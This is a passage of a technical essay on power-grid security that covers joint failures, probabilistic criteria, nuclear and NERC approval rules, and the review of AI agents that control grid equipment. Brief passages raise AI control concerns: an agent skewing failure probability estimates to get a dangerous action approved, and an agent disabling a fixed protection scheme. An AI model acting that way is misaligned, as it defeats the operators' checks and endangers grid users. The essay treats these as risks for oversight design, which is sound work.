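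European operators record a high-voltage violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. In Spain the voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to the part of the panel's report reprinted in the gruizlegal blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). The overvoltage therefore did not count as a violation, and neither oscillation met any of the reporting criteria. If the plants had stayed connected, the official statistics might have contained no trace of the overvoltage. A checker's log should keep such near misses, because they are the easiest way to find out that its model is wrong.

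## Failures that come together: South Australia 2016 and Great Britain 2019

The Spanish plants that disconnected in April 2025 all reacted to the same high voltage. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together for one reason. The N-1 criterion leaves out most such failures on the assumption that two pieces of equipment rarely fail at once, which is reasonable for unrelated faults. But generators in South Australia in 2016 and Great Britain in 2019 failed together because they shared a software setting or reacted badly to the same disturbance.

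### South Australia: a limit the operator did not know about

On the afternoon of 28 September 2016, two tornadoes about 170 kilometres apart damaged three 275-kilovolt circuits in South Australia almost simultaneously. Each short circuit pulled the voltage down for about a tenth of a second, until relays disconnected the line. The voltage dipped six times within two minutes. *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report by Australia's market operator, AEMO, states that wind turbines stayed connected during each dip, as they are required to. But the control software in many turbines also counted the dips and cut the turbine's output once the count passed a preset limit.

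| Wind farms | Dips allowed in two minutes | Dips registered | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallett, Hallett Hill, North Brown Hill, The Bluff, Clements Gap | 2 | 3 | 198 MW |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | 6 | 194 MW |
| Mt Millar | No such limit | 5 | 65 MW |
| Waterloo | 10 | 6 | 26 MW, briefly |

The first nine farms lost 456 MW in less than seven seconds. Mt Millar's turbines, which had a different design, dropped to zero power during every voltage dip and recovered slowly. About 35 MW of the loss came from turbines that shut down because of strong wind.

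More power then flowed in from neighbouring Victoria to fill the gap. Within a second of the last reduction, a protection scheme disconnected the overloaded link. This left South Australia about 1,000 MW short of its demand of 1,826 MW, and the whole grid collapsed. About 850,000 customers lost power.

Before the storm damage, AEMO's tools correctly showed that the grid met the N-1 criterion. The largest loss of generation on the contingency list was about 260 MW, from a group of wind farms that share a connection. None of the nine farms lost more than 85 MW, so the grid could have withstood the failure of any one of them.

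AEMO did not know about the limit because the manufacturers' simulation models left it out. Operators rarely test a wind farm by causing a real short circuit, which would endanger the grid, so they check the models against faults that happen to occur. Until that day, nobody had reported a farm tripping after repeated dips. Even with the right models, ordinary contingency analysis would have missed the problem, because the count of dips would restart at zero for each simulated failure.

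The shared setting mattered more than the storm damage. In AEMO's simulations without the shared setting, South Australia stayed connected to Victoria, even when high winds shut down another 200 MW of wind power. AEMO cannot rule out that something later in the storm would have caused a blackout anyway.

The limit was meant to protect the turbines from mechanical stress and overheating, but the owners found that they could raise it without damaging the machines. From 3 October, AEMO treated the loss of several wind farms as a single contingency and restricted their combined output until the owners had changed the setting.

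### Great Britain: two power stations and many small generators

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400-kilovolt line north of London. Relays cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, which is routine. The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the British energy regulator, lists what happened next.

| When | What was lost | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Small generators whose relays detected a shift in the voltage | 150 MW |
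| Within about a second | Hornsea 1, an offshore wind farm | 737 MW |
| Within about a second | The steam turbine at Little Barford, a gas-fired power station | 244 MW |
| As the frequency fell | Small generators whose relays detected the rapid fall | 350–430 MW |
| After about a minute | A gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 MW |
| When the frequency reached 49 hertz | Probably more small generators | 200 MW |

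The system operator held enough fast reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW, slightly more than the largest single loss on its list. After the first four steps the shortfall was already about 1,500 MW, and it eventually reached at least 1,990 MW. When the frequency fell below 48.8 hertz, automatic relays disconnected 1.15 million customers, who had been using 892 MW. This relieved the grid by only 350 MW, apparently because another 550 MW of small generators disconnected at the same time. All customers had power again within 45 minutes.

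Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, an assessment for Ofgem, points out that the same network fault triggered the loss of both power stations. National Grid ESO, the system operator at the time, called the double loss "an extremely rare and unexpected event", which it would have been if the two failures had been independent.

The dip in voltage had made the control software at Hornsea 1 unstable. The same instability had appeared ten minutes earlier without causing a loss of power. The manufacturer's simulations had also found problems with the voltage control, though only at a higher output, and the owner had planned a software update for 13 August. Nobody had told the system operator about these problems. At Little Barford, the control system shut down the turbine because its three independent speed sensors disagreed. Ofgem never learned why they disagreed,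 but thought the lightning fault was probably the cause. Having three sensors allowed the turbine to keep running if one failed, but not if a disturbance affected several.

The small generators disconnected for a more obvious common reason. Many had relays set to trip when the grid's frequency changed faster than 0.125 hertz per second, so they disconnected together once it did. Ofgem also heard that some generators might have had protection settings from the manufacturer that neither their owners nor the local network companies knew about, much like the limit in South Australia.

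Ofgem found no breach by the system operator that had contributed to the blackout, because the rules did not require it to prepare for losing both power stations at once. But Ofgem also noted that if both circuits of one line near Hull had failed that afternoon, the grid would have lost at least 1,600 MW, including small generators. British rules do list the failure of both circuits of a line among the faults the operator must prepare for. But the operator normally counted the small generators that the fault would disconnect only when the risk was higher than usual, as in bad weather, or when preparing for their loss was cheap enough.

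### The arithmetic of joint failures

A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures and

$$\frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

possible pairs. Suppose each component fails in a given hour with probability $p = 0.001$. If failures are independent, a particular pair fails in the same hour with probability $p^2$, or one in a million. If one cause always disables both, the probability is $p$, or one in a thousand.

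A failure rate of 0.001 per hour is far too high for most grid equipment, since each component would fail almost nine times a year. If each component failed once every ten years, some pair out of the 499,500 would still fail within the same hour about once every 1.8 years, even if all failures were independent. Most of these pairs would be too far apart to matter, so it is reasonable to leave them off the contingency list as long as failures are independent.

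In practice, only some failures have a shared cause. Reliability engineers often describe this with a fraction $\beta$, the share of a component's failures that also disable its partner. The probability that both fail is then roughly

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.05$, this is about 51 in a million, or 51 times the independent value, and almost all of it comes from the first term. Adding a third identical component hardly helps, because the shared cause disables that one too.

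Weather can link failures even when no component affects another. According to Bell, faults on overhead lines can be 1,000 to 10,000 times as frequent in storms or very high winds as in normal weather. Suppose storms account for one hour in 1,000 and multiply the normal fault rate $q$ by 1,000. The average rate is then about $2q$, so an engineer who assumed independence would expect two particular lines to fail together with probability $4q^2$. The true average is about $1{,}000q^2$, which is 250 times as high, because nearly all joint failures happen during storms.

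### Longer contingency lists

The simplest remedy is to add joint failures to the list. The test still gives a clear yes-or-no answer, and auditors can see which failures it covers. British operators already have to prepare for the loss of both circuits on one set of towers. They may normally let this cut off up to 1,500 MW of supply, but in bad weather they must limit the loss to 300 MW if they can do so cheaply.

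Even a list of every pair of components would miss failures like the one in South Australia, which involved nine wind farms. Grouping components by what they share is more efficient. If the 1,000 components use 20 versions of control software, the operator can add 20 cases, one for each version, in which all the components using that version fail together. AEMO recommended considering something similar for what it called "type" risks, in which many mass-produced generating units of the same model trip together.

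The operator can group components only by features it knows they share. AEMO could not have grouped wind farms by a setting that was missing from its models. Manufacturers would need to disclose software versions and protection settings, and the operator would have to update the groups after every software change.

Preparing for more failures also costs money. The *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) from NESO, Britain's current system operator, estimates that covering all the simultaneous losses in its model would cost an extra £20 million a year, down from £370 million in the 2022 estimate. The figure fell mainly because NESO now assumes it would use fast reserve, much of it from batteries, instead of paying power stations to change their output. However, covering all these losses would sometimes take up to 3,000 MW of this reserve, more than the market can supply.

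### Probabilistic criteria

Another option is to weigh each failure by its probability and the damage it would do. The European research project GARPUR, which ran from 2013 to 2017, developed such a criterion for system operators. In simplified form, the operator chooses the action $u$ that minimises

$$C(u) + \sum_{c \in S} \pi_c D_c(u),$$

where $C(u)$ is the cost of the action, $S$ the set of failures under study, $\pi_c$ the probability of failure $c$, and $D_c(u)$ the damage that $c$ would then cause. Two conditions apply. The probability of an unacceptable outcome has to stay below a fixed limit, and so does the total expected damage from failures outside $S$. The second condition means that the operator cannot ignore a joint failure just because it involves two components.

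The result depends heavily on how often failures share a cause. Suppose a precaution costs £2,000 an hour and would prevent £50 million of damage if two components failed together. With $p = 0.001$ and independent failures, the expected damage is only £50 an hour, so the precaution is not worth its price. If one failure in 100 has a shared cause, the expected damage is about £550 an hour, still less than the precaution costs. If five in 100 do, it is about £2,550, and the operator should pay for the precaution. Few operators have enough data on joint failures to tell one in 100 from five in 100.

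Since the 2019 blackout, Britain has used a probabilistic method for one part of grid security, frequency control. NESO estimates how often the frequency would fall below certain levels under different policies, and compares this with each policy's cost. Its 2025 report recommends covering every loss of a single generating unit or similar source, but not every combined loss of several. Instead, NESO would hold another 200 MW of fast reserve at all times.

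| Extra fast reserve | Cost per year | Frequency falls to 49.2 hertz | Frequency falls to 48.8 hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | Once in 7 years | Once in 26 years |
| 200 MW | £3.2 million | Once in 23 years | Once in 30 years |
| 400 MW | £6.5 million | Once in 30 years | Once in 32 years |

Customers start to lose power when grid frequency falls to 48.8 hertz. By these figures, the first 200 MW of reserve would prevent one such event about every 190 years, at a cost of roughly £600 million per event. That would be poor value on its own, but the reserve also prevents many smaller drops in frequency. The N-1 criterion provides no way to judge whether a precaution is worth its cost.

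The estimates have changed sharply, though. NESO used to assume that a large simultaneous loss would happen once in 20 years. After reviewing events from 2019 to 2024, it changed this to once in 1.3 years. The estimated risk of frequency falling to 49.2 hertz without extra reserve then rose from once in 27 years to once in 7.3 years, although the grid had become no less secure. NESO derives the probability from six years of data, using cases in which two or more units tripped within ten minutes. Bell considers such events too rare for high confidence in any estimate. In its later evidence to the regulator, NESO says that it sets these likelihoods conservatively because the data are so limited.

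Bell nevertheless supports the general approach. His main complaints are that NESO did not present its evidence clearly enough and that its method does not define an acceptable level of risk. NESO also wanted to lower the minimum inertia (the energy stored in spinning machines, which slows changes in frequency), a change estimated to save £96 million a year. In December 2025 the regulator, Ofgem, could not reach a conclusion on these proposals and asked for more evidence. It approved them in May 2026, according to a later update to its consultation page, *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025).

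An approval rule for an AI agent could use probabilities to decide which joint failures belong on the contingency list. Using them to decide whether a single action passes would be risky, because an agent that could influence the estimates could get a dangerous action approved by making a joint failure look ten times less likely. Years might pass before anyone had enough data to notice.

### What the rule does to the grid over time

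Both remedies test the grid as it is now, but a security rule also influences how the grid develops. *Long-term effect of the n-1 criterion on cascading line outages in an evolving power transmission grid* (Ren, Dobson and Carreras, 2008) simulates a grid in which demand grows slowly, random outages sometimes start cascades, and planners strengthen the grid when it would otherwise fail the N-1 test. Cascades involving many lines still occur. Growing demand keeps using up the capacity that planners add, and sometimes several outages happen together.

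In related simulations, Carreras, Dobson and colleagues found that measures against small blackouts can make large ones more likely. If small failures no longer lead to upgrades, the grid can run closer to its limits, and a large disturbance then spreads further.

These models compare policies over decades and cannot be used to decide whether to open a particular switch tonight. They also use small test grids, linear power flow and simple investment rules. Real grids have a better record than the simulations might suggest. Bell notes that Britain's transmission grid has hundreds of unplanned outages every year, but that there have been very few major losses of supply.

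The simulations point to a risk with AI agents. Human operators often leave more margin than the rule requires, because they are cautious or lack the time to find the exact limit. An agent that minimises cost would use up this margin, as in the triangle network, where the cheapest secure setting puts the local generator at exactly 50 MW. The grid would pass the same test as before but have less room for joint failures that the test does not cover.

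### The nuclear rules

Nuclear regulators have dealt with the same problem for longer. The single-failure criterion of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires safety systems to do their job even if any single component fails. If one event causes several failures, the NRC counts them as a single failure. Designers usually meet the criterion with redundancy. For example, four separate channels might each measure reactor pressure, and the reactor shuts down if at least two of them send a shutdown signal.

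Suppose a system has four channels and fails only when at least three of them fail to respond. If each channel fails independently with probability 0.001, the probability that the system fails is about four in a billion. Now suppose all four channels run the same program, and a flaw in it makes them all miss the danger with probability one in 100,000. The system is then about 2,500 times as likely to fail, and a fifth channel with the same program would make almost no difference.

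A software flaw also fits badly with the idea of a component that fails. Nothing breaks, and each channel does exactly what its program tells it to do. The NRC has therefore had a separate policy on common-cause failures of digital systems since 1993. The version the Commission adopted in May 2023, in its decision on the staff paper SECY-22-0076, has four points:

- The applicant must assess whether the plant has enough defence in depth and diversity to deal with common-cause failures of the digital system. The greater the system's importance to risk, the more thorough the assessment must be.
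- The applicant must analyse each postulated common-cause failure with realistic assumptions, a risk-informed method, or both.
- The assessment must show that each such failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or is not significant for risk. If a failure is significant and other measures are inadequate, the applicant must provide a diverse means of performing the same or a different function.
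- The main control room must have independent and diverse displays and manual controls for critical safety functions, unless the applicant proposes another approach that is as safe.

The applicant must also document why a diverse means is unlikely to suffer the same common-cause failure. A second computer with identical software cannot meet this condition, however well engineers separate its cables and power supply. The diverse means could instead be a simpler device, or an operator with a manual switch if there is enough time to use it. It need not meet the full standards for safety equipment, as long as it is reliable enough for its task. The 2023 policy also accepts measures other than diversity if the applicant justifies them.

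Writing the software twice does not fully solve the problem either. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification, then ran all the versions on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because different programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult places.

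### Many copies of one AI model

Copies of an AI model are more alike than the wind farms in South Australia. They have the same learned parameters, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Their errors are correlated even when their answers vary randomly, because they all have the same gaps in what they learned. They may also depend on the same provider, whose servers can fail, or on a shared usage limit that many copies reach at once during an emergency.

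A second copy of the agent is therefore a weak backup. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 1,000, and half of these errors come from the model itself. Both copies would then make the same error together about once in 2,000 hours, instead of once in a million hours if their errors were independent. A checker that runs the same model has the same weakness.

Copies can also do more damage by acting wrongly than by stopping. Suppose 20 copies each control a 50 MW battery that is supplying the grid at full power. If all the copies stop and the batteries shut off, the grid loses 1,000 MW, about what Britain's reserve could cover in August 2019. If all the copies misread a price signal and start charging their batteries at full power, the grid has to make up 2,000 MW. Each copy's command might pass the N-1 test on its own, since it changes the balance by only 100 MW.

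The contingency list therefore needs at least two more cases for every model in use: all its copies stop, and all its copies take the most harmful action their permissions allow. If the grid cannot withstand the second case, the operator has to run fewer copies or limit each one with a device the model cannot override. In this example, if the 1,000 MW of reserve had nothing else to cover, the operator could run at most ten copies.

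Bell describes a similar danger with simple software, when many car chargers or heaters switch on at the same moment because the electricity price has changed. He suggests small random delays. These would also help with AI agents, because the checker could examine the first few actions before the rest followed, but they would not correct a mistake that all the copies share. Operators can also stagger updates by installing a new version on a few copies first, so that a new flaw does not reach them all on the same day.

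Using several different models would reduce the risk, but probably not in proportion to their number, since developers train them on much of the same data. It would also mean testing each model separately. With identical copies, one correction fixes them all, as when the wind farms in South Australia raised their limits within weeks. An operator could reasonably choose identical copies if the grid can withstand all of them failing together. The fallback should then be something much simpler than another AI model, such as a fixed controller that holds each battery at a safe output.

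## What must be shown before an automatic or AI controller may act

Fixed controllers already act on the North American grid without waiting for a person. A typical Remedial Action Scheme disconnects a generator moments after a line fails, because the remaining lines could not carry its output. In *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, Henneberg and Erwin counted 552 such schemes in about 2016, just over half of them in the western region.

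A scheme like this lets the operator send more power over existing lines, but if it acts at the wrong moment, it causes a contingency itself. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (standard PRC-012-2), which took effect in the United States in January 2021, therefore requires the owner to get approval before putting a scheme into service. This standard is the closest existing model for approving an AI agent, although the reviewer approves the controller as a whole and not each of its actions.

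### Approval before service

The owner sends the reliability coordinator a file describing the contingencies and grid conditions that trigger the scheme, the actions that follow, the equipment and settings, and the studies showing that the actions work. The owner must also show that the scheme doesn't interfere with other automatic systems. The coordinator has four months to review the file, unless the two agree on another schedule, and can ask for more information. The owner has to resolve every problem the coordinator finds before switching the scheme on. If the scheme affects several coordinators' areas, each of them has to approve it.

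NERC gave this task to reliability coordinators because they see the widest area and are unlikely to have business ties to the owner. An earlier version had left the reviews to the regional bodies. According to Henneberg and Erwin, FERC objected that these bodies also audit compliance with the standards, which created a potential conflict of interest. The regions had also used different review processes and definitions of a scheme.

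After a scheme is approved, a planning coordinator must evaluate at least once every five full calendar years whether it still works and would still be safe if it malfunctioned, because the grid may have changed. For example, if a scheme disconnects a particular group of customers and their demand grows, it may disconnect too much.

The owner must test the scheme's functions at least every six years. Each time the scheme operates, or fails to operate when needed, the owner has 120 days to find out whether the conditions justified the action, whether the scheme responded as designed, whether it solved the problem, and whether it had harmful side effects. If the owner finds a deficiency, it has six months to develop a plan to correct it.

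### Testing a scheme that trips a generator

Suppose a power station has three generators of 200 MW each and two identical lines to the rest of the grid. Each line normally carries 300 MW and can carry at most 450 MW. If one line fails, the other has to carry 600 MW, a third more than its limit. The owner installs a scheme that detects the loss of a line and trips one generator, which reduces the flow to 400 MW.

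One of NERC's tests concerns a scheme that fails to act. If a single component of the scheme is faulty, the grid must still meet the requirements for the event that the scheme was built to handle. Here the event is the loss of one line, after which all flows must stay within ratings. A scheme with only one detector fails the test because, if the detector misses the loss, the remaining line carries 600 MW and may trip too, which would cut off the whole station.

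The owner may be able to trip more generation than necessary instead of duplicating every component. If the scheme sends trip signals to two generators over separate channels, the flow still falls to 400 MW when one channel fails. If both channels work, the flow falls to 200 MW, and the grid has to manage without the two generators' 400 MW. A person can also serve as the backup if the line can bear the overload long enough for them to act.

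The other test covers a scheme that acts when it shouldn't. If a single component malfunctions and the scheme trips generation while both lines are in service, the grid must remain stable, avoid a cascade, and stay within its equipment ratings and voltage limits. A grid that can cover a sudden loss of 300 MW would pass if the scheme tripped one generator, but could fail if a fault in a shared processor tripped two, a loss of 400 MW. Tripping two generators can therefore solve the first problem but cause the grid to fail this test.

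Voting between several detectors can deal with both problems, as far as they come from the detectors. Assume that the scheme trips one generator, and that each detector misses one real line failure in 100 and wrongly reports a failure in one lightning storm out of 100. If the detectors err independently, the results are:

| Detectors | One stays silent when the line fails | One wrongly reports a failure | Line failures missed | Storms with a false trip |
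|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No trip, line overloaded | 200 MW lost | 1% | 1% |
| Two, either can trip | Correct trip | 200 MW lost | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two, both must agree | No trip, line overloaded | No effect | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three, two must agree | Correct trip | No effect | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Three copies of an AI model would not achieve the 0.03%, because they would tend to misread the same situations. If all three voters share a model, a reviewer should treat it as a single component and ask what happens if it malfunctions in all of them.

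### The worst an agent could do

To apply the test for acting wrongly to an AI agent, a reviewer needs to know what the agent can command and whether the grid would withstand it, but not how the agent makes decisions. The generator scheme has only a few wrong actions to simulate. According to NERC, the worst case is often when all of a scheme's programmed actions happen at once.

An agent that can open any combination of 30 circuit breakers presents the reviewer with $2^{30}-1$ cases, more than a billion. Simulating only the case where all 30 open is not enough, because a smaller combination may be worse. But if a separate device lets the agent open only one breaker, and then blocks further commands until a checker has tested the new state, the reviewer has 30 cases to simulate for each starting state. Restricting what the agent can command may therefore be more useful than studying the model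 more closely.

NERC has a lighter procedure for schemes that could do little harm. The coordinator can designate a scheme as "limited impact" if neither a wrong action nor a failure to act could cause or contribute to a cascade, an uncontrolled split, instability, voltage collapse or poorly damped oscillations in the wider grid. The designation exempts the scheme from both single-component tests, and the owner has to test its functions only every 12 years. A scheme can qualify even if its failure would overload a line, as long as studies show that the damage would stay within a defined area.

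An agent that controls one small battery might qualify for the designation because the battery is small, even if the agent is unreliable. But a coordinator that approved each agent separately would miss the danger of many copies making the same mistake at once. The word "contribute" gives the coordinator grounds to refuse the designation because, as Henneberg and Erwin explain, a scheme need not be the sole cause of the harm. The coordinator should assess all copies of a model together and reconsider the designation whenever someone installs more.

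### Whether an AI agent is a Remedial Action Scheme

NERC defines a Remedial Action Scheme as a scheme "designed to detect predetermined system conditions and automatically take corrective actions". These actions include tripping generators or customers, adjusting generation, and reconfiguring the grid. The definition excludes fourteen kinds of equipment and control. A controller outside these exclusions counts as a Remedial Action Scheme only if it meets the rest of the definition.

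An AI system that watches for the loss of a particular line and then trips a generator would meet the definition, which doesn't depend on the kind of software making the decision. An agent with the general task of keeping the grid secure at the lowest cost is a much less clear case, because nobody has predetermined the conditions it responds to, and cutting a generator's output to save money doesn't correct anything. Its owner would therefore have a better argument for avoiding the review, even though such an agent could do more damage than a simple tripping scheme.

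Three of the exclusions in NERC's glossary matter most for AI agents:

- *Sequences that an operator starts.* An automatic sequence is excluded if a system operator alone starts it by hand. NERC uses "system operator" here for an individual in a control room, so a sequence that an AI agent starts would not qualify.
- *Reactor and capacitor switching.* A controller is excluded if it remotely switches shunt reactors or capacitors to regulate voltage and people would otherwise do this by hand.
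- *Generator controls.* These include automatic generation control, which continually adjusts the output of power stations to keep supply and demand in balance.

The first exclusion covers an agent that prepares a switching sequence for a person to start. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at the Texas grid operator, where the software gives operators insights and recommendations and the operators make the decisions. However, the exclusion depends on who starts the sequence, so it applies even if that person has checked nothing. At Landesbergen in 2006, a person started switching that nobody had simulated.

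The exclusion for reactors and capacitors makes sense for a simple controller that follows a voltage reading, but it is harder to justify for an AI agent, which might switch many reactors at once for reasons nobody anticipated. In Spain, disconnecting reactors was one of the steps that used up the grid's margin before the blackout. In North America, an agent whose only task was to switch such equipment could use up the margin in the same way without a review under PRC-012-2.

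An approval rule for AI agents should therefore apply to any agent that can send commands to grid equipment, whatever the commands are for, rather than rely on this definition. It should also cover an agent that only makes recommendations, if operators have too little time to check them.

### Fixed logic and model updates

NERC's review depends on engineers being able to write down what the controller will do. The owner has to document the detection logic and settings, and the coordinator checks that the logic connects the right actions to the right conditions. For the generator scheme, one sentence is almost enough: if either line is out and the station produces more than 450 MW, trip one generator. For a learned controller, the equivalent document would be a list of perhaps millions of parameters, and no reviewer could use it to predict the controller's actions.

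The functional tests rest on the same assumption. The owner feeds known grid conditions into the scheme and compares its response with the expected one. A correct operation during a real disturbance can also count as the test for the parts involved. This is reasonable for fixed logic, which will respond the same way next time unless something breaks. But a learned controller that trips the right generator at 590 MW may not do so at 610 MW, and a language-model agent may even respond differently to the same input. For these systems, one correct operation is weak evidence, and a test every six years is far too infrequent.

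After a disturbance, the owner of a fixed scheme can check its response against the written logic. The owner of an AI agent can still ask whether the action helped, but has no written logic for judging whether the agent "responded as designed".

The standard is stricter about changes. An owner needs a new review for what NERC calls a functional modification, which is any change to:

- the conditions or contingencies that the scheme monitors
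- the actions it can take
- its hardware, beyond a like-for-like replacement
- its logic, beyond correcting existing errors
- its level of redundancy.

The owner can adjust a scheme's threshold without a new review, for example by having it become active when the flow on a power station's two lines exceeds 450 MW instead of 500 MW. A review is required if a new customer's connection divides one of those lines into separate sections, because the scheme then has to monitor three lines. Replacing an old relay with a modern one is exempt only if the owner doesn't use the new relay to add logic.

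Retraining an AI model would most likely count as a change of logic. NERC exempts changes that only correct errors, but this exemption should not apply to retraining, which can change many parameters at once and may alter the model's behaviour in situations unrelated to the error. In a conventional program, engineers can often identify the code they corrected and check what depends on it. Changing an agent's instructions or tools can also be a functional modification, even if the model stays the same. For example, instructing the agent to watch another power line changes the conditions it monitors, and giving it access to another switch changes the actions it can take.

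These reviews would be too slow for many AI products. If a company released a new model every three months and each review took four months, the newest approved version would always be out of date. The owner therefore has to be able to keep the approved version, and the supplier must not replace it without notice. An agent that kept learning during operation would change constantly, so no approval of its logic could remain valid.

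One solution is to separate the tests that depend on the model from those that don't. If the grid can withstand every command that an external device allows the agent to send, that result holds for any version of the model, as long as the grid and the agent's permissions stay the same. Tests of whether the agent acts when it should, and whether its actions help, do depend on the model, so the owner has to repeat them after every update.

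At the power station, the owner could keep the fixed scheme and let the AI agent reduce the output earlier, for example when a storm approaches. If an update made the agent worse at this, the scheme would still trip a generator after a line failed. Reviewers could then concentrate on whether the agent could disable or interfere with the scheme.

### Rules written specifically for AI

NERC has no binding standard for AI in grid operation. According to a commentary on Energy Central, NERC's cybersecurity standards contain nothing for or against AI because almost all of them were written before generative AI became important. NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but a white paper creates no duties or approval scheme.

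A standard could follow, but probably not soon. The August draft of NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) lists AI tools among the subjects that will take up most of the work in the next three years. It includes projects on cloud services and the effects of large computing loads, but none on AI tools or on revising PRC-012-2. NERC also expects to finish replacing its process for writing standards in the second half of 2027. Under the present process, 82% of first ballots on new or revised standards failed in 2026, as of the draft.

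In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to understand the risks of AI, use it only where the benefits justify them, set up clear governance and testing, and keep people able to oversee the system and take over. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. This advice would rule out using a language model as the last line of defence against a cascading failure, but not necessarily as an assistant that proposes actions to a separate checker.

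The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further because it is law. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to be safety components in managing and operating certain critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. Providers must manage each system's risks throughout its life, test it before putting it on the market, document it, enable it to keep logs, and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

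As with NERC's definition, it is unclear whether the wording covers agents with a general task. The Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. An AI system that guards against overloads fits this description better than one that runs the grid from minute to minute. But the Act's general definition also includes components whose failure would endanger people or property, which could cover both.

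For infrastructure, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself. That is weaker than NERC's review, in which an independent coordinator can refuse approval. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This is more practical than a new four-month review after every update, but it depends on the provider correctly predicting what the system will learn.

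Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires a company that lets an AI system control critical infrastructure, wholly or in part, to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Act requires the policy after the company has deployed the system, so having one is not a condition for switching the system on.

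None of these rules requires a test of each action before an agent carries it out. They differ in what they do examine:

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | What it examines | Names failures the grid must survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's PRC-012-2 | Yes | The whole scheme | Yes, including the scheme's own faults |
| NERC's white paper on AI | No | How organisations use AI | No |
| Guidance from CISA and its partners | No | Mainly the organisation, partly the system | No |
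| EU AI Act | Yes, once the duties apply | The whole AI system and its provider's procedures | No, the provider identifies the risks |
| Montana's law | Yes | The organisation's policy | No |

A European provider could fill part of this gap without a change in the law. The AI Act requires providers to test against measures defined in advance but largely leaves them to choose suitable ones. For an agent that operates a grid, the provider could use the system operator's contingency list and add the agent's own faults. The system operator would have to supply the list and keep it up to date.

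## Learned controllers in simulated grids

Researchers working with simulated grids have tried testing each action before it is carried out. Most used learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation rather than from written rules. Their experiments give a rough idea of how much the N-1 test helps and how much computing time it takes.

### The competitions

Much of this work grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that began in 2019 under the French grid operator RTE. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* that they wanted to encourage reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. According to AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions*, the 2026 edition is part of a European research project that also planned competitions for railways and air traffic.

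*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 rules. The agent runs a simulated grid with 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators for one week, in five-minute steps. It sees the grid's layout, the load on every line, every generator's output, a forecast for the next hour, and the maintenance schedule. It can open and close lines, split a substation into two busbars, change generator output, curtail wind and solar power, and use batteries. In each step, it may rearrange one substation and switch one line in each of three regions. It can also simulate an action before taking it.

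An opponent disconnects lines without warning. It can attack 22 of the 186 lines and is more likely to attack heavily loaded ones. Attacks last two hours on average. A line trips if it stays overloaded for more than three steps in a row or carries more than twice its limit. The run ends early if the power flow no longer has a solution, which the competition treats as a blackout, or if the generators cannot deliver the changes the agent requests.

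Operating cost, including the cost of a blackout, makes up 80% of the score. The rest depends on how much of the available renewable energy the agent uses. Both parts run from −100 to 100, and an agent that does nothing gets zero for operating cost. The score does not require the grid to meet the N-1 criterion. The opponent never attacks the other 164 lines, so an agent loses no points if the failure of one of them would start a cascade, unless planned maintenance removes that line.

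The 2023 edition came closer to the N-1 test because agents also had to raise an alert when they expected to be unable to handle a line failure in the next hour (Artelys, *Artificial agents designed to run a power network*, 2024). Artelys, a software company and one of the top entrants, scored 61 points for its alerts, against 49 and 47 for its closest rivals. An agent can therefore run the grid well and still be poor at predicting when it is about to fail.

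### Learning by trial and by imitation

In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions in the simulator and receives a numerical reward. The reward might be a fixed amount for every step the grid keeps running, minus penalties for overloads and for costly changes in generation. Training adjusts the controller's parameters to make actions with a high long-term reward more likely.

In imitation learning, an expert controller, usually a slow one, runs the grid first. A neural network then learns to predict which action the expert would take in each state. This is simpler and faster, but the network is trained only on states the expert reached. If its own mistakes take the grid into other states, it has no examples to follow.

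### What is lost when a network replaces the check

*Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) measured how well a neural network can replace an N-1 check. Each run simulated one day on a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. At each step, an agent could rearrange one substation, but it acted only if at least one line had reached 97% of its limit.

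The greedy agent simulates every possible rearrangement and picks the one with the lowest peak loading. The N-1 agent first discards the actions that would overload a line. For each remaining action, it simulates the loss of each line on a list, and it picks the action with the lowest peak loading after the worst loss. If every action would lead to immediate collapse after some loss, it behaves like the greedy agent.

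The neural network learned from about 196,000 decisions made by the N-1 agent on the full grid and by the greedy agent on grids with one line missing. On the test data, it chose the same action as the expert 76% of the time. De Jong and colleagues also tried combining the network with some simulation. In the test with random outages, an opponent disabled one of six lines for four hours, twice a day.

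| Agent | Days completed, no outages | Days completed, random outages | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 59.80% | 46.6% | – |
| Greedy | 99.73% | 81.8% | 0.68 s |
| N-1 | 100% | 92.4% | 4.7 s |
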